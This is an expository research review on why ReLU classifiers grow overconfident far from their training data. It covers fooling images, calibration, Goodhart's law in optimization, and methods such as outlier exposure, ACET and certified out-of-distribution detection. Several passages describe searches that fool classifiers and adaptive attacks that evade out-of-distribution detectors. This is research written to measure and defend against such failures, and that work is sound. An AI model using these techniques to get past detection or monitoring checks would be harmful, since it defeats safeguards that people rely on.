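A ReLU (rectified linear unit) replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. A ReLU network alternates these units with weighted sums. For any input, some units output zero and the others pass their values on. As long as the same units are active, the network's output for each class is an affine function of the input, meaning a weighted sum plus a constant. The network therefore divides the input space into a finite number of convex, flat-sided regions, with a different affine function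 in each.

The proof multiplies an input x by a growing number α, so the points αx form a ray from the origin.

1. The ray eventually enters a region and never leaves it. A convex region contains the whole straight line between any two of its points, so a ray that leaves a region cannot return to it. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray must run out of new ones.
2. In that last region, the score of class k is α(vₖ · x) + bₖ, where vₖ and bₖ are fixed. The class with the largest vₖ · x gains on every other class at a constant rate as α grows.
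3. The probability of the leading class is 1 / (1 + Σ exp(−αgⱼ + cⱼ)). The sum runs over the other classes, gⱼ is the rate at which the leader gains on class j, and cⱼ is a constant. Every gⱼ is positive, so each exponential shrinks to zero and the probability tends to 1.

With ten classes, a gain of 0.5 over each rival per unit of α, and all constants at zero, the probability is 94.3% at α = 10 and 99.96% at α = 20.

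The theorem requires that no two classes have identical weights within a region, and Hein and colleagues consider it hardly imaginable that a normally trained network would violate this. The theorem holds for almost every direction, and the direction determines which class is predicted. It also covers convolutional and residual networks, as long as their other components are piecewise affine. Temperature scaling divides both gⱼ and cⱼ by T, so an input only has to move about T times as far to reach the same confidence.

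Combining several networks does not necessarily remove the problem. *Know Your Limits* (2020) extends the analysis to groups of ReLU networks and to repeated predictions with randomly disabled units, and shows that common measures of their uncertainty settle at fixed values as an input moves far along a ray. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (2020) gets better results by replacing the single set of weights with a normal distribution over them, which holds confidence far from the training data to a limit below 1. That limit can still be high, and *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020) reports that such networks can remain overconfident, though less so than ordinary ones.

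*Exactness at Inference* (2026) warns that people often overstate the scope of this result, which applies only to ReLU networks. Many recent networks, including transformers, contain layer normalization, a step that rescales the values inside a layer to a standard mean and spread. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (2025) argues that one such step is enough to keep a network's outputs stable far from the data. Stable outputs can still be confident. For example, a constant two-class score of 10 gives a probability of 0.99995. The ReLU theorem doesn't cover the vision transformer ViT-B/16, yet in experiments by Gupta and colleagues that model was easier to fool with static than ResNet-50 was, so the theorem cannot be the only explanation for fooling images.

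### Noise images inside the permitted range

To test the theorem, Hein and colleagues took 10,000 images of random noise and searched for the smallest multiplier, starting from 1, that brought an ordinary network's confidence on each image to 99.9%. They found one for every image. The median was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 28.1 for one trained on photographs of house numbers.

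The multiplied inputs were mostly not valid images, because pixel values have to stay between 0 and 1. The theorem requires unbounded input values, so it does not directly apply to images, as Hein and colleagues acknowledged. They therefore set every out-of-range value to the nearest limit and classified the results again. At least 98.7% of the images still had confidence above 95%. At a multiplier of 28.1, about 96% of uniformly random values exceed the maximum, so a typical image from the house-number test would have been nearly white with scattered specks.

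They also ran a search that stayed within the permitted range throughout. It started from smoothed noise and changed each pixel value by up to 0.3 to maximize the network's confidence. The table gives the results for ordinary training.

| Training data | Mean confidence, real test images | Mean confidence, smoothed noise | Mean confidence, noise after the search | Median multiplier for 99.9% | Above 95% after returning to range |
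|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.1% | 46.3% | 100.0% | 1.5 | 98.7% |
| House numbers | 98.0% | 72.0% | 100.0% | 28.1 | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.9% | 82.5% | 100.0% | 8.1 | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.1% | 61.4% | 100.0% | 9.9 | 99.8% |

Before the search, confidence was a fair guide to whether an image was real, and an almost perfect one for digits. After the search, a random CIFAR-10 test photograph had higher confidence than a random optimized noise image only about 3.5% of the time. The optimized images did not resemble the training photographs. Temperature scaling could lower all the confidences, but with two classes it could not move any photograph ahead of a noise image that had outranked it, and with ten it could do so only through the rare reversals described above.

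Hein and colleagues concluded that the network itself has to change, because correcting its outputs afterwards is not enough. The theorem does not apply to radial basis function networks because of their design. Training a network to give low confidence on noise also helped considerably within the permitted range of inputs.

### Calibrated near the data and certain far away

Nobody knows the exact probability that a photograph belongs to a class, so it is hard to measure how wrong a classifier is far from its training data. Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025), in *Calibrated and uncertain?*, avoided this problem by generating points on a plane from two overlapping classes with known densities. They trained six methods on up to 10,000 points, nearly all within about 30 units of the centre, then tested them at distances of 80 to 120 and 700 to 1,000 units.

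Four of the methods used neural networks:

- an ensemble, which averages several networks;
- an ensemble with a modified training loss;
- evidential deep learning, which also estimates how much evidence supports each class;
- Monte Carlo dropout, which repeats a prediction with random units disabled.

The other two were a Gaussian process and a Dirichlet process mixture, both Bayesian methods whose complexity can grow with the data. Each method estimated a probability and the uncertainty in that estimate.

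All six methods were reasonably well calibrated where data were plentiful. Far from the data, the neural methods mostly gave probabilities close to 1 with almost no uncertainty. The Gaussian process stayed near 0.5 and was highly uncertain. The Dirichlet mixture was also highly uncertain, but its probability drifted towards 1 as the training set grew, probably because of numerical errors. The researchers tried many network sizes and training settings, but the ReLU networks that gave less extreme predictions far from the data had also learned the ordinary data badly. Replacing ReLU with tanh, whose output is bounded, helped only sometimes.

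The extreme probabilities were sometimes accurate. In the outer part of one dataset, the neural estimates almost matched the true frequencies, while the two cautious methods stayed too close to 0.5. To distinguish correct certainty from accidental certainty, Grefsrud and colleagues gave both classes the same density, so the right answer was 0.5 everywhere. Far from the data, three of the neural methods produced probabilities that varied widely with the training settings and the direction from the centre. Evidential learning could return 0.5, but with almost no uncertainty, so a user could not have told from its output that the point was far from the data.

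The problems were simple and two-dimensional, and Grefsrud and colleagues caution against generalizing beyond the three datasets and six methods. The study still shows that, even in an easy problem, a classifier's predictions can be well calibrated near the data and certain far from it.

They also explain why one estimate cannot easily be both unbiased and cautious. Suppose s of N observations in some part of the space belong to class A. A standard Bayesian estimate of the probability of A is

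(s + c) / (N + 2c)

where c sets the strength of a prior belief that the classes are equally likely. With c = 0, known as the Haldane prior, the estimate is simply the observed frequency, s/N. It is unbiased, meaning that it equals the true frequency on average over repeated samples. But a single observation of class A gives a probability of 1 with a variance of 0, as if one case had settled the matter. With c = 1, the Bayes–Laplace prior, the same observation gives 2/3, and with no observations at all the estimate is 1/2 instead of the undefined 0/0.

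With 700 members of A among 1,000 observations, the two estimates are 0.7000 and 0.6996, so the choice of prior hardly matters where data are plentiful. Most of the data in a calibration test come from such regions. An optimizer can reach regions with no observations, where the prior alone determines the estimate. Neural networks behaved as though they had the Haldane prior, but Grefsrud and colleagues caution against relying much on this after-the-fact interpretation, since the linear growth of ReLU scores may explain the behavior just as well.

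### Regressional and extremal Goodhart

Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, makes a more general argument about calibration in the essay *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*. The essay responds to Stuart Armstrong's claim that an AI system could overcome Goodhart's law by representing its uncertainty about the right objective. Demski calls an estimate calibrated if nobody could improve it by systematically raising or lowering it according to its size.

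Demski argues that calibration largely deals with regressional Goodhart, the milder failure that comes from random noise. A learner whose highest estimates have often proved too high will lower them. In Demski's example, options that the learner estimates above 0.99 turn out to be worth 0.5 on average. Once it corrects those estimates, the best remaining options are those at about 0.989. This correction changes which option wins because it moves some high estimates below lower ones, which temperature scaling with two classes cannot do. When a commenter asked why an overestimate matters if the top option is still the best one, Demski accepted that an order-preserving correction at the last step changes no decision.

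Extremal Goodhart is different because it involves values the learner has rarely or never encountered. Calibrated learning guarantees only that errors will shrink with experience, perhaps at some known rate. It does not guarantee accuracy on the first visit to an unfamiliar region, which a strong search may reach immediately.

The same commenter objected that a properly calibrated system would recognize an unfamiliar case, widen its range of estimates and ask a person for guidance. Demski agreed that extremal Goodhart is essentially a shift in the input distribution caused by hard optimization, but called the commenter's proposal "knows-what-it-knows" learning, in which a system makes no claim without enough evidence. Calibrated learning only corrects systematic over- or underconfidence. The dispute is partly about what "calibrated" means. The stronger property the commenter described would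 help a search, but temperature scaling does not provide it, and none of the neural methods that Grefsrud and colleagues tested had it consistently.

The exchange also covered averaging several classifiers. The commenter expected that an option with a high average rating across many plausible objectives would usually be a familiar one that all of them rate well. Demski replied that this holds for moderate searches. Objectives learned from the same data agree on familiar options and differ elsewhere, so a hard search can find an unfamiliar option that most of them rate extremely highly and a few rate very low. Averaging probabilities limits this more than averaging raw scores does. With ten equally weighted classifiers, one enormous raw score can outweigh nine low ones, but one probability can add at most 0.1 to the average. The average can still reach 0.9 when one classifier gives the input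 a probability of zero. Demski mentions a weighted product as an alternative, which is zero whenever any factor is. The commenter also pointed out that the ensemble need not contain the correct objective, provided some member gives a low rating whenever the correct one would.

Demski's argument is conceptual and includes no experiments. The noise results fit the argument well, because confidence was informative about ordinary noise but became misleading once a search had maximized confidence.

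### Calibrating on the optimizer's own outputs

Since calibration always refers to a distribution, one could try to calibrate a classifier on the images that a search produces. This would require running the search many times from varied starting points and asking people to judge each result. The judges would need a "none of the classes" option, which ordinary training labels lack. If they accepted 5 of 100 optimized images as cats, a calibrated probability for those images would be about 5%. Two-class temperature scaling could not produce so low a probability, because σ(a/T) stays above 0.5 for every positive score a. The correction would need at least an added constant.

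Stronger claims require more human judgments. A probability of 0.9997 implies about 3 failures in 10,000 outputs. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below that, people would have to check about 10,000 outputs and find no failures. They may also disagree about strange images, and *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* questions corrections that assume a single right label in such cases.

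Existing labels are a poor substitute for labels on the new inputs. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) found that temperature scaling did best on most language models when the test questions came from the same distribution as those used to fit it. On questions from a different distribution, it raised one LLaMA model's calibration error from 0.178 to 0.251. Some methods give more weight to labelled examples that resemble the new inputs. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (Penso, 2025) explains that the resulting accuracy estimates are still too optimistic, because classifiers remain more accurate on the original data even after adaptation. Fooling images may not resemble any labelled examples.

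The search now maximizes the corrected probability instead of the original score. If the correction preserves the order of the scores, a two-class search finds the same images as before, and the correction only makes their reported probabilities accurate. If it changes the order, the search finds different images that nobody has judged yet. The probabilities need to be accurate for these new images too, so people would have to repeat the judging and fitting until the search results stopped changing, and there is no general guarantee that the results would settle.

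A correction that uses only the score also gives the same probability to real and optimized images with the same score. Suppose 1,000 real photographs and 1,000 optimized images all have a score of 8, and people accept 999 of the photographs but only 20 of the optimized images. The calibrated probability for a score of 8 is 1,019/2,000, or about 51%. That is right for the pool, but far too low for the photographs and far too high for the optimized images. To separate the two groups, the probability has to depend on something other than the score, such as how closely the input resembles known data.

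## Building a probability that falls away from known data

A classifier with a third class, for inputs that belong to neither A nor B, does not have to divide all the probability between those two. If the third class is spread widely enough, it becomes a more likely source than A or B for any input far from the data, and the probability of A falls there.

### Adding an "anything else" class

Call the third class C. Bayes' rule then gives the membership probability of A:

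P(A|x) = p(x|A) p(A) / [ p(x|A) p(A) + p(x|B) p(B) + p(x|C) p(C) ]

In the earlier example of two classes on a line, A and B were normal with means 2 and −2 and variance 1. Suppose now that A and B each make up 45% of inputs and C the other 10%, and that C is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 10. A factor common to all three densities cancels, which leaves

P(A|x) = 0.45 e^(−(x−2)²/2) / [ 0.45 e^(−(x−2)²/2) + 0.45 e^(−(x+2)²/2) + 0.01 e^(−x²/200) ]

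The 0.01 is C's share of 0.10 divided by its standard deviation of 10, because a wider normal curve is lower in proportion.

| x | Probability of A with two classes | Membership probability of A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.462 |
| 2 | 0.9997 | 0.978 |
| 4 | 1 − 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.868 |
| 5 | 1 − 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.362 |
| 6 | 1 − 3.8 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.018 |
| 10 | 1 − 4.2 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 9.4 × 10⁻¹³ |

The probability of A now peaks at about x = 2.07, where it is about 0.98. The peak is slightly to the right of A's centre because moving a little to the right makes B less likely and hardly changes the density of A. The third class also corrects the earlier case in which A had variance 4. In that case, the probability of A at x = −10 falls from 0.999998 to about 6 × 10⁻⁷.

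If a search started at x = 10, far from the data, gradient ascent on the membership probability would barely move, because the slope there is only about −7 × 10⁻¹². The slope of the probability's logarithm is about −7.9, so ascent on the logarithm would head back towards A at once.

Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, show that the membership probability is always a product of two factors:

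P(A|x) = P(A|x, known class) × P(known class|x)

The first factor is the ordinary class probability, and the only one that temperature scaling adjusts. At x = 10, the first factor is almost exactly 1 and the second is about 10⁻¹². A developer can therefore keep an existing classifier and multiply its output by the output of a discriminator, a second model trained to separate the known classes from everything else.

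### How wide and how common the added class should be

The standard deviation of 10 and the share of 10% were arbitrary. The next table varies both, with A and B splitting the remaining share equally.

| Share of C | Standard deviation of C | Best x | Probability at best x | x beyond which it is under 0.5 | Probability at x = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 10 | 2.07 | 0.978 | 4.80 | 9.4 × 10⁻¹³ |
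| 0.01 | 10 | 2.26 | 0.998 | 5.57 | 1.0 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 0.50 | 10 | 2.03 | 0.836 | 3.83 | 1.0 × 10⁻¹³ |
| 0.10 | 100 | 2.23 | 0.998 | 5.50 | 5.7 × 10⁻¹² |
| 0.10 | 2 | 2.67 | 0.946 | 5.43 | 3.1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 0.10 | 1 | none | rises towards 1 | never | 1 − 3.4 × 10⁻⁹ |

Raising the assumed share from 1% to 50% hardly moves the best input, but it lowers the membership probability there from 0.998 to 0.836. A membership probability of 0.95 therefore means little unless the reader knows the assumed share. No experiment can determine the correct share for a search, because the search's outputs are not draws from any population.

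The width of C can matter much more. When C is the same width as A, the log odds of A against C are ln 4.5 + 2x − 2, which rise without limit as x increases, so the original problem returns. C's density has to fall more slowly than A's in every direction the search can take. This is easy to ensure on a line but much harder for photographs.

The share can at least be changed without retraining. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, give the correction, which adds a constant to the discriminator's score:

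Δ = ln [ (new known share / new unknown share) × (old unknown share / old known share) ]

Discriminators usually train on equal numbers of known and unknown inputs. Raising the known share to 90% adds ln 9, or about 2.2, to the log-odds that an input is known, so an input that had a 50% chance of being known now has a 90% chance.

### Networks whose scores fade with distance

Radial basis function (RBF) networks lose confidence far from the data without any added class. The score of class k is a sum over stored training points x₁, x₂ and so on:

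score of k = Σ αₖₗ e^(−γ ‖x − xₗ‖²)

The α's are learned weights and γ sets how quickly a point's influence fades. Far from every stored point, all the scores are close to zero, so the K classes get nearly equal probabilities. Hein and colleagues worked out how far is far enough. Let r be the distance to the nearest training point, and let D be the largest total difference between the weights of any two classes. Every class probability is within ε of 1/K once

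r² ≥ (1/γ) ln [ D / ln(1 + Kε) ]

This holds because two scores can differ by at most D e^(−γr²), and the condition keeps that difference below ln(1 + Kε). With ten classes, γ = 1 and D = 100, every probability is between 9% and 11% at any distance r above 2.64. Making D ten times larger raises that distance only to 3.04.

Hein and colleagues had also proved the opposite for ReLU networks, whose confidence approaches certainty along almost any ray. They left a comparable guarantee for neural networks as an open problem, and in the meantime tried to train networks to be less confident away from known data.

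### Training for low confidence on noise

Their first method, confidence enhancing data augmentation (CEDA), fills half of every training batch with noise images. Some are random values and others are training images with their pixels shuffled. All are then smoothed so that neighbouring pixels have similar values. The usual loss applies to the real images. On the noise images, an added term penalizes the highest class probability, which pushes all the probabilities towards 1/K, where K is the number of classes.

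The second method, adversarial confidence enhanced training (ACET), runs a search during training for noise images that the network classifies with high confidence. The network is then trained to give those images low confidence. Hein and colleagues had used the same search earlier, with the same limit of 0.3 per pixel. They ran it for 40 steps in training and 200 in testing, so the test was harder than the training. The table gives mean confidence for networks trained on CIFAR-10.

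| Test images | Ordinary training | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.949 | 0.946 | 0.948 |
| Smoothed noise | 0.825 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Worst-case noise, after the search | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 |
| House numbers | 0.800 | 0.327 | 0.263 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 0.764 | 0.761 | 0.764 |
| Classrooms | 0.738 | 0.735 | 0.745 |
| ImageNet photographs of other classes | 0.757 | 0.749 | 0.744 |

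On unoptimized noise, CEDA's confidence was 0.100, the lowest possible with ten classes. A search starting from the same noise brought it back up to 0.985, while ACET's confidence stayed at 0.112 under such a search. ACET's error rate on CIFAR-10 was 8.44%, against 8.87% for ordinary training. The difference between CEDA and ACET depended on the data, and with handwritten digits CEDA was enough to keep confidence on worst-case noise at 0.102.

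ACET did not remove the high-confidence regions further from the data. When Hein and colleagues repeated their test with multiplied noise images, the CIFAR-10 network still reached 99.9% confidence, although the median multiplier needed rose from 8.1 to 45.3 with ACET. For CIFAR-100, the median was 9.9 with or without ACET. After they returned the pixels to the permitted range, only 3.4% of the CIFAR-10 cases kept a confidence above 95%, compared with 99.9% after ordinary training, but 50.2% of the house-number cases still did with ACET.

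Confidence barely fell on photographs similar to those in CIFAR-10. Neither method trained the network to handle a photograph of a classroom, for example, which has the smooth areas and edges of a CIFAR-10 picture but contains none of the dataset's ten kinds of object.

### Training on unrelated photographs

Real pictures can be used instead of noise. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, trained classifiers to give every class equal probability on a large and varied collection of web images, excluding any that also appeared in CIFAR. They then tested the classifiers on other kinds of outlier. At a threshold that caught 95% of these outliers, the share of genuine photographs wrongly flagged fell from 34.9% to 9.5% for CIFAR-10 and from 62.7% to 38.5% for CIFAR-100.

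The variety of the outliers mattered more than their number. About 50,000 of the web images worked almost as well as the full collection, but using CIFAR-10 as the outliers for a CIFAR-100 classifier barely helped. When Hendrycks and colleagues made outliers by adding noise to images, the classifier memorized the noise pattern and was no better at detecting new kinds of outliers.

Outlier exposure does not produce a membership probability exactly. Bitterwolf and colleagues derived what a perfectly trained network would output for class y:

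P(known class|x) × P(y|x, known class) + (1/K) × [1 − P(known class|x)]

Far from the data, this probability settles at 1/K instead of zero, which can trap a search. In the example on a line, the output for A would be about 0.989 near A's centre, 0.011 at B's centre and 0.5 at x = −10. Gradient ascent starting at x = −3 would therefore move left, away from both classes, and end on the plateau at 0.5. A network with a separate "anything else" output has no such plateau, because its probability of A goes to zero far from the data.

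### A joint model with a guarantee

Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards Neural Networks That Provably Know When They Don't Know*, built the two densities into the classifier. Their model keeps an ordinary network for the class probabilities and adds one density for known data and another for everything else. Each density is a Gaussian mixture, a sum of 100 bell-shaped curves. The model combines them with the class probabilities as in the formula above, so its output also levels off at 1/K.

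Gaussian mixtures describe images poorly compared with modern generative models, but their values far from the data are easy to calculate. Meinke and Hein required every curve in the "anything else" mixture to be wider than every curve for known data, a condition not met in the last row of the table of widths. With this condition, they proved that each class probability approaches 1/K as distance from the data grows, even if the model contains a ReLU network. For any chosen margin, they also give an explicit distance at which the probability is within that margin of 1/K.

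Their second guarantee covers a whole ball of inputs around a chosen point. Within a ball of radius R, no input can be more than R closer to a known-data curve than the centre is, or more than R further from an "anything else" curve. Evaluating both mixtures at those extremes gives an upper bound b on the ratio of the known density to the other density. If the two kinds of input are equally common, no class probability inside the ball can exceed

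(1/K) × (1 + Kb) / (1 + b)

With ten classes, keeping every probability below 11% requires b to be at most about 0.011. The "anything else" density must be at least 89 times the known density throughout the ball.

To compare methods, they took 200 images of uniform noise, found the largest ball around each that their model could certify at this level, and searched inside it for the input to which each method gave the highest confidence. Each search had 500 steps and 50 restarts. For CIFAR-10, they counted a search as successful if it found an input with higher confidence than the median real photograph. Every search succeeded against an ordinary network, an ensemble of five networks and outlier exposure, but none succeeded against ACET or the joint model. With outlier exposure, a random photograph had higher confidence than a random noise image 98.8% of the time before the search and 0.0%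 of the time after it.

The test favoured the joint model because it covered only regions where that model had a guarantee. The large balls contained no training or test photographs, so the model did not achieve its guarantee by rejecting real data wholesale. However, it gave 5.3% of genuine CIFAR-10 test photographs a confidence below 11%, and a search that maximizes its output would avoid pictures like those. Its error rate rose only from 5.6% to 5.8%.

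### Whether the stand-in is good enough

Every method that adds an "anything else" class, explicitly or implicitly, needs examples of that class or a formula for it. Nobody can sample from all possible images that belong to none of the known classes, so the examples or formula can only be a stand-in, and a critic can object that the membership probability is only as good as that stand-in.

Morteza and Li (2021), in *Provable Guarantees for Understanding Out-of-distribution Detection*, recommend modelling only the known data and rejecting inputs with a low density, and they illustrate this with the same two normal distributions used here. This method still has an implicit stand-in for unknown data, because Bitterwolf and colleagues proved that ranking inputs by density gives the same order as a perfect discriminator between known data and uniform noise. For images, that noise looks like television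 static. Learning to separate photographs from static provides little information about other photographs or other kinds of nonsense, and learned density models do assign some foreign images a higher density than their own training data.

Stand-ins made of real photographs also miss some kinds of outlier. Bitterwolf and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with an extra output for "anything else", using pictures from Open Images, a large public collection. At a threshold that accepted 95% of genuine CIFAR-10 photographs, the extra output let through 0.05% of new Open Images pictures but 72.0% of CIFAR-100 photographs. The confidence of an ordinary classifier trained without outliers let through 60.4% of the CIFAR-100 photographs. Multiplying the two factors, as the membership probability does, reduced the figure to 55.2%. They recommend this product as the safest choice when nobody knows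 what the outliers will look like, since an input scores well only if both factors are high.

A network's resistance to attack depends on the kind of search used in training as well as the kind of image. The ACET network that resisted Meinke and Hein's attack had trained on searches that began at web images. Meinke and Hein also trained a version on searches that began at uniform noise, as the attack did, and expected it to do better. Instead, the attack succeeded against this second version in 64.5% of cases on CIFAR-10 and 96.5% on CIFAR-100, compared with 0% and 3.5% for the first. According to Meinke and Hein, this happened because the second version had trained against changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, whereas the attack measured distance differently and could reach images outside that range.

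Tang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence*, chose a stand-in much closer to real photographs. They compress the training pictures into short codes and calculate an optimal transport map, which moves a simple distribution onto those codes with the least total movement. The map changes direction abruptly between some neighbouring codes. They blend codes across these breaks, decode the results into pictures with features of more than one class, and train the classifier to be unsure about them. The table shows the mean confidence, in per cent, of CIFAR-10 classifiers in their experiments.

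| Test images | Ordinary training | ACET | Joint model, noise stand-in | Optimal-transport blends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case noise | 98.9 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 26.4 |
| House numbers | 84.2 | 82.2 | 72.5 | 13.2 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 86.0 | 82.4 | 76.0 | 64.8 |
| Classrooms | 77.2 | 65.2 | 55.9 | 30.4 |
| Error rate on CIFAR-10 | 5.8 | 6.9 | 5.9 | 7.5 |

The blends reduced confidence on foreign photographs far more than noise did, but they protected less against a search that starts from noise, and they raised the error rate. ACET's large improvement on house numbers in the original experiments did not reappear here, so results for any one foreign dataset should be read cautiously.

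Tang and colleagues also ran the joint model with two stand-ins on CIFAR-100. With noise as the stand-in, the model's mean confidence on worst-case noise was 1.0%, the minimum for a hundred classes, but it misclassified 50.7% of the real test photographs. With web images, it misclassified 23.8%, a normal error rate, but its confidence on worst-case noise rose to 46.5%.

The objection is therefore largely right for images. The stand-in for "anything else" does not have to be perfect, since the example on a line gave nearly the same answer for very different shares and widths. But for an optimizer, its density must be large enough relative to the known density everywhere the search can reach, and a missed region is a serious problem even if almost no natural image falls in it.

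### Detectors under attack

Ordinary tests of outlier detection use fixed collections of images, so they cannot find such regions. Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022), in *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, re-examined a range of CIFAR-10 detectors, including several designed to resist attack. Earlier evaluations had often attacked the classifier but not the detector's score, or had limited changes to as little as 1/255 per pixel. When changes of up to 8/255 targeted the detection score directly, almost all the detectors did worse than guessing. Part of that attack made detectors score real photographs as outliers. Someone optimizing an output has no reason to do this, so the result overstates the danger for a search.

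They also argue that training on outliers works only if those outliers closely resemble the ones the detector will face. Hendrycks and colleagues had concluded that close resemblance was unnecessary, but they tested with natural and synthetic outliers not optimized against the classifier. Optimized outliers are a harder test, so both conclusions can hold.

A mathematical bound on confidence holds however strong the attack is. Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, trained classifiers by minimizing a guaranteed upper limit on confidence around each outlier. Meinke and colleagues object that this method was restricted to shallow networks, reached only about 91% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and does not scale to ImageNet. Their 2021 design applies the guarantee only to the discriminator, so the classifier can be any network.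 If the discriminator's probability of "known class" cannot exceed q anywhere near an outlier, the final confidence there cannot exceed 1/K + q(K − 1)/K, where K is the number of classes. With ten classes and q = 0.2, the limit is 28%, even if the search has completely fooled the classifier.

Newer detectors without such bounds have not solved the problem. *TriScore* (2026) describes a detector that combines several signals from a trained classifier, and tests it against an attack designed with knowledge of the detector. The attack maximizes a weighted sum of two objectives, a wrong label and a low outlier score. With the detection threshold set to flag 5% of ordinary images, the best weighting left 86% to 99% of inputs both misclassified and undetected, depending on the network. An attack on the classifier alone did so for 16% to 77%. The paper concludes that its detector is not robust to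 this attack. *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (2026) smooths scores with random noise, and reports that more noise improved accuracy under attack but reduced it on unaltered images.

The attacks and the local guarantees concern limited changes to a starting image. Someone optimizing an output may change every pixel completely, and so leave the certified ball around any image, where the local guarantee holds. Guarantees about distance, like those for RBF networks and the joint model, apply only far enough from the training data. Because pixel values are bounded, a search may not be able to get that far, and it can also stay in the region between, where neither kind of guarantee applies.

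## Training the classifier on inputs that exploit it

When a search finds images that fool a classifier and are unlike anything in its training set, an obvious response is to add those images to the training set. Nguyen and colleagues tried this in 2014 on the networks they had fooled. Later methods run the search throughout training, which changes what the classifier's score responds to.

### A class for fooling images

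Nguyen and colleagues added images from their patterned search to the training set as an extra class, trained a new network on the enlarged set, and searched again for images that fooled it.

For handwritten digits, the first round added 6,000 fooling images to the training set, about as many as there were examples of each digit, and each later round added 1,000 more. Median confidence in the new fooling images dropped to 72.5% for the fourth network and 76.1% for the seventh, but recovered each time. It was 99.15% for the fifteenth network, even though fooling images made up about a quarter of the training set by then. The error rate on real digits stayed close to 1% throughout.

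On ImageNet, one round of retraining reduced the median confidence from 88.1% to 11.7%. This worked only when the extra class of fooling images was much larger than the others, with 9,000 images against about 1,300 for an ordinary class. Nguyen and colleagues suspected that retraining worked better on ImageNet because patterned images are easier to distinguish from photographs than from digits. They also showed the network 70 recognizable pictures that Picbreeder visitors had bred with the same encoding. It put 45 of them in the fooling class, although it had never seen pictures like them. The network had learned to detect the image generator's style, whether or not the picture showed anything.

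The 11.7% is therefore weak evidence about searches that build images in other ways. Gupta and colleagues later found only partial protection on newer networks. The labels were also doubtful, because everything taken from the selected search runs went into the fooling class, even though some evolved images, including a strawberry and a bagel, resembled their targets.

### Searching for errors during training

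Adversarial training searches for new errors at every step of training. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, expressed it as a min-max problem:

minimize over θ: the average over examples (x, y) of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the network's weights, x is a training image and y is its label. The loss L is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability. S is the set of allowed changes to the image, usually all those that change no pixel value by more than a fixed amount ε.

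Training alternates between two steps:

1. The inner search looks for the allowed change that raises the loss most. It uses projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes a small step along the sign of the gradient, moves any value that has gone beyond the radius back to the limit, and repeats.
2. The outer update adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the altered image, which keeps its original label.

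ACET, which trains on worst-case noise, also uses an inner search, but it trains the classifier to give the result low confidence instead of a particular label.

A linear classifier shows why this removes fragile features. Suppose a pixel value averages 0.505 in class A and 0.495 in class B. A positive weight w on that pixel moves the average score 0.005w from the midpoint towards the correct class, so the weight helps in ordinary training. If the radius is 0.01, however, the inner search can move the score 0.01w the other way. The average score then ends up 0.005w on the wrong side of the midpoint, so training pushes the weight towards zero. A pixel whose class averages each differ from the midpoint by 0.1 would keep its weight.

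Nobody can be sure that the inner search finds the worst change for a deep network. Mądry and colleagues restarted the search from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The searches ended at different points with very similar losses, so they conjectured that a network resistant to PGD would resist any attack that relies on gradients. They acknowledged that isolated points with much higher loss might still exist.

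"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" reports that its best digit network kept 89% accuracy under the strongest attacks tested, and its best CIFAR-10 network kept 46%. Both needed far more capacity than ordinary classification requires, because a boundary that keeps its distance from every training image has to be more complicated than one that only separates the classes. Training is also slower, since with seven inner steps each update takes about eight passes through the network instead of one.

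Adversarial training usually also lowers accuracy on unaltered images. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Classifier Can Do More*, compared nine adversarial training methods on CIFAR-10 using AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. An ordinary network classified 96.1% of unaltered images correctly and none under attack. Networks trained with the nine methods classified 82% to 88% of unaltered images correctly, and 50% to 56% under attack.

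### What a robust classifier's score leads to

Adversarial training was meant to keep a classifier's labels correct on inputs altered to fool it, but it also changes the results of searching for high-scoring inputs. In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) generated images by maximizing the class score of an adversarially trained ResNet-50. Each search started from a blurry random image with roughly the colours and layout of the target class, and took 60 gradient steps. The results were recognizable animals and objects, even though the method used no generative network and no penalty for unnatural pixels.

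Santurkar and colleagues measured changes by Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all values. They trained the ImageNet classifier against changes of up to 3 and let the search move up to 40. The classifier's good behaviour extended more than ten times further than its training required.

The ImageNet samples did better than those from BigGAN, then a leading image generator, on one common measure of image quality and much worse on another. The Inception Score is high when a separate classifier, Inception, labels individual images confidently and the whole set covers many classes. The samples scored 259.0, against 233.1 for BigGAN. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares Inception's internal responses to generated and real images, and lower is better. The samples scored 36.0, against 7.4 for BigGAN. Santurkar and colleagues explained that their images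 are essentially adversarial examples, which tend to fool other classifiers too and so inflate a measure based on confidence.

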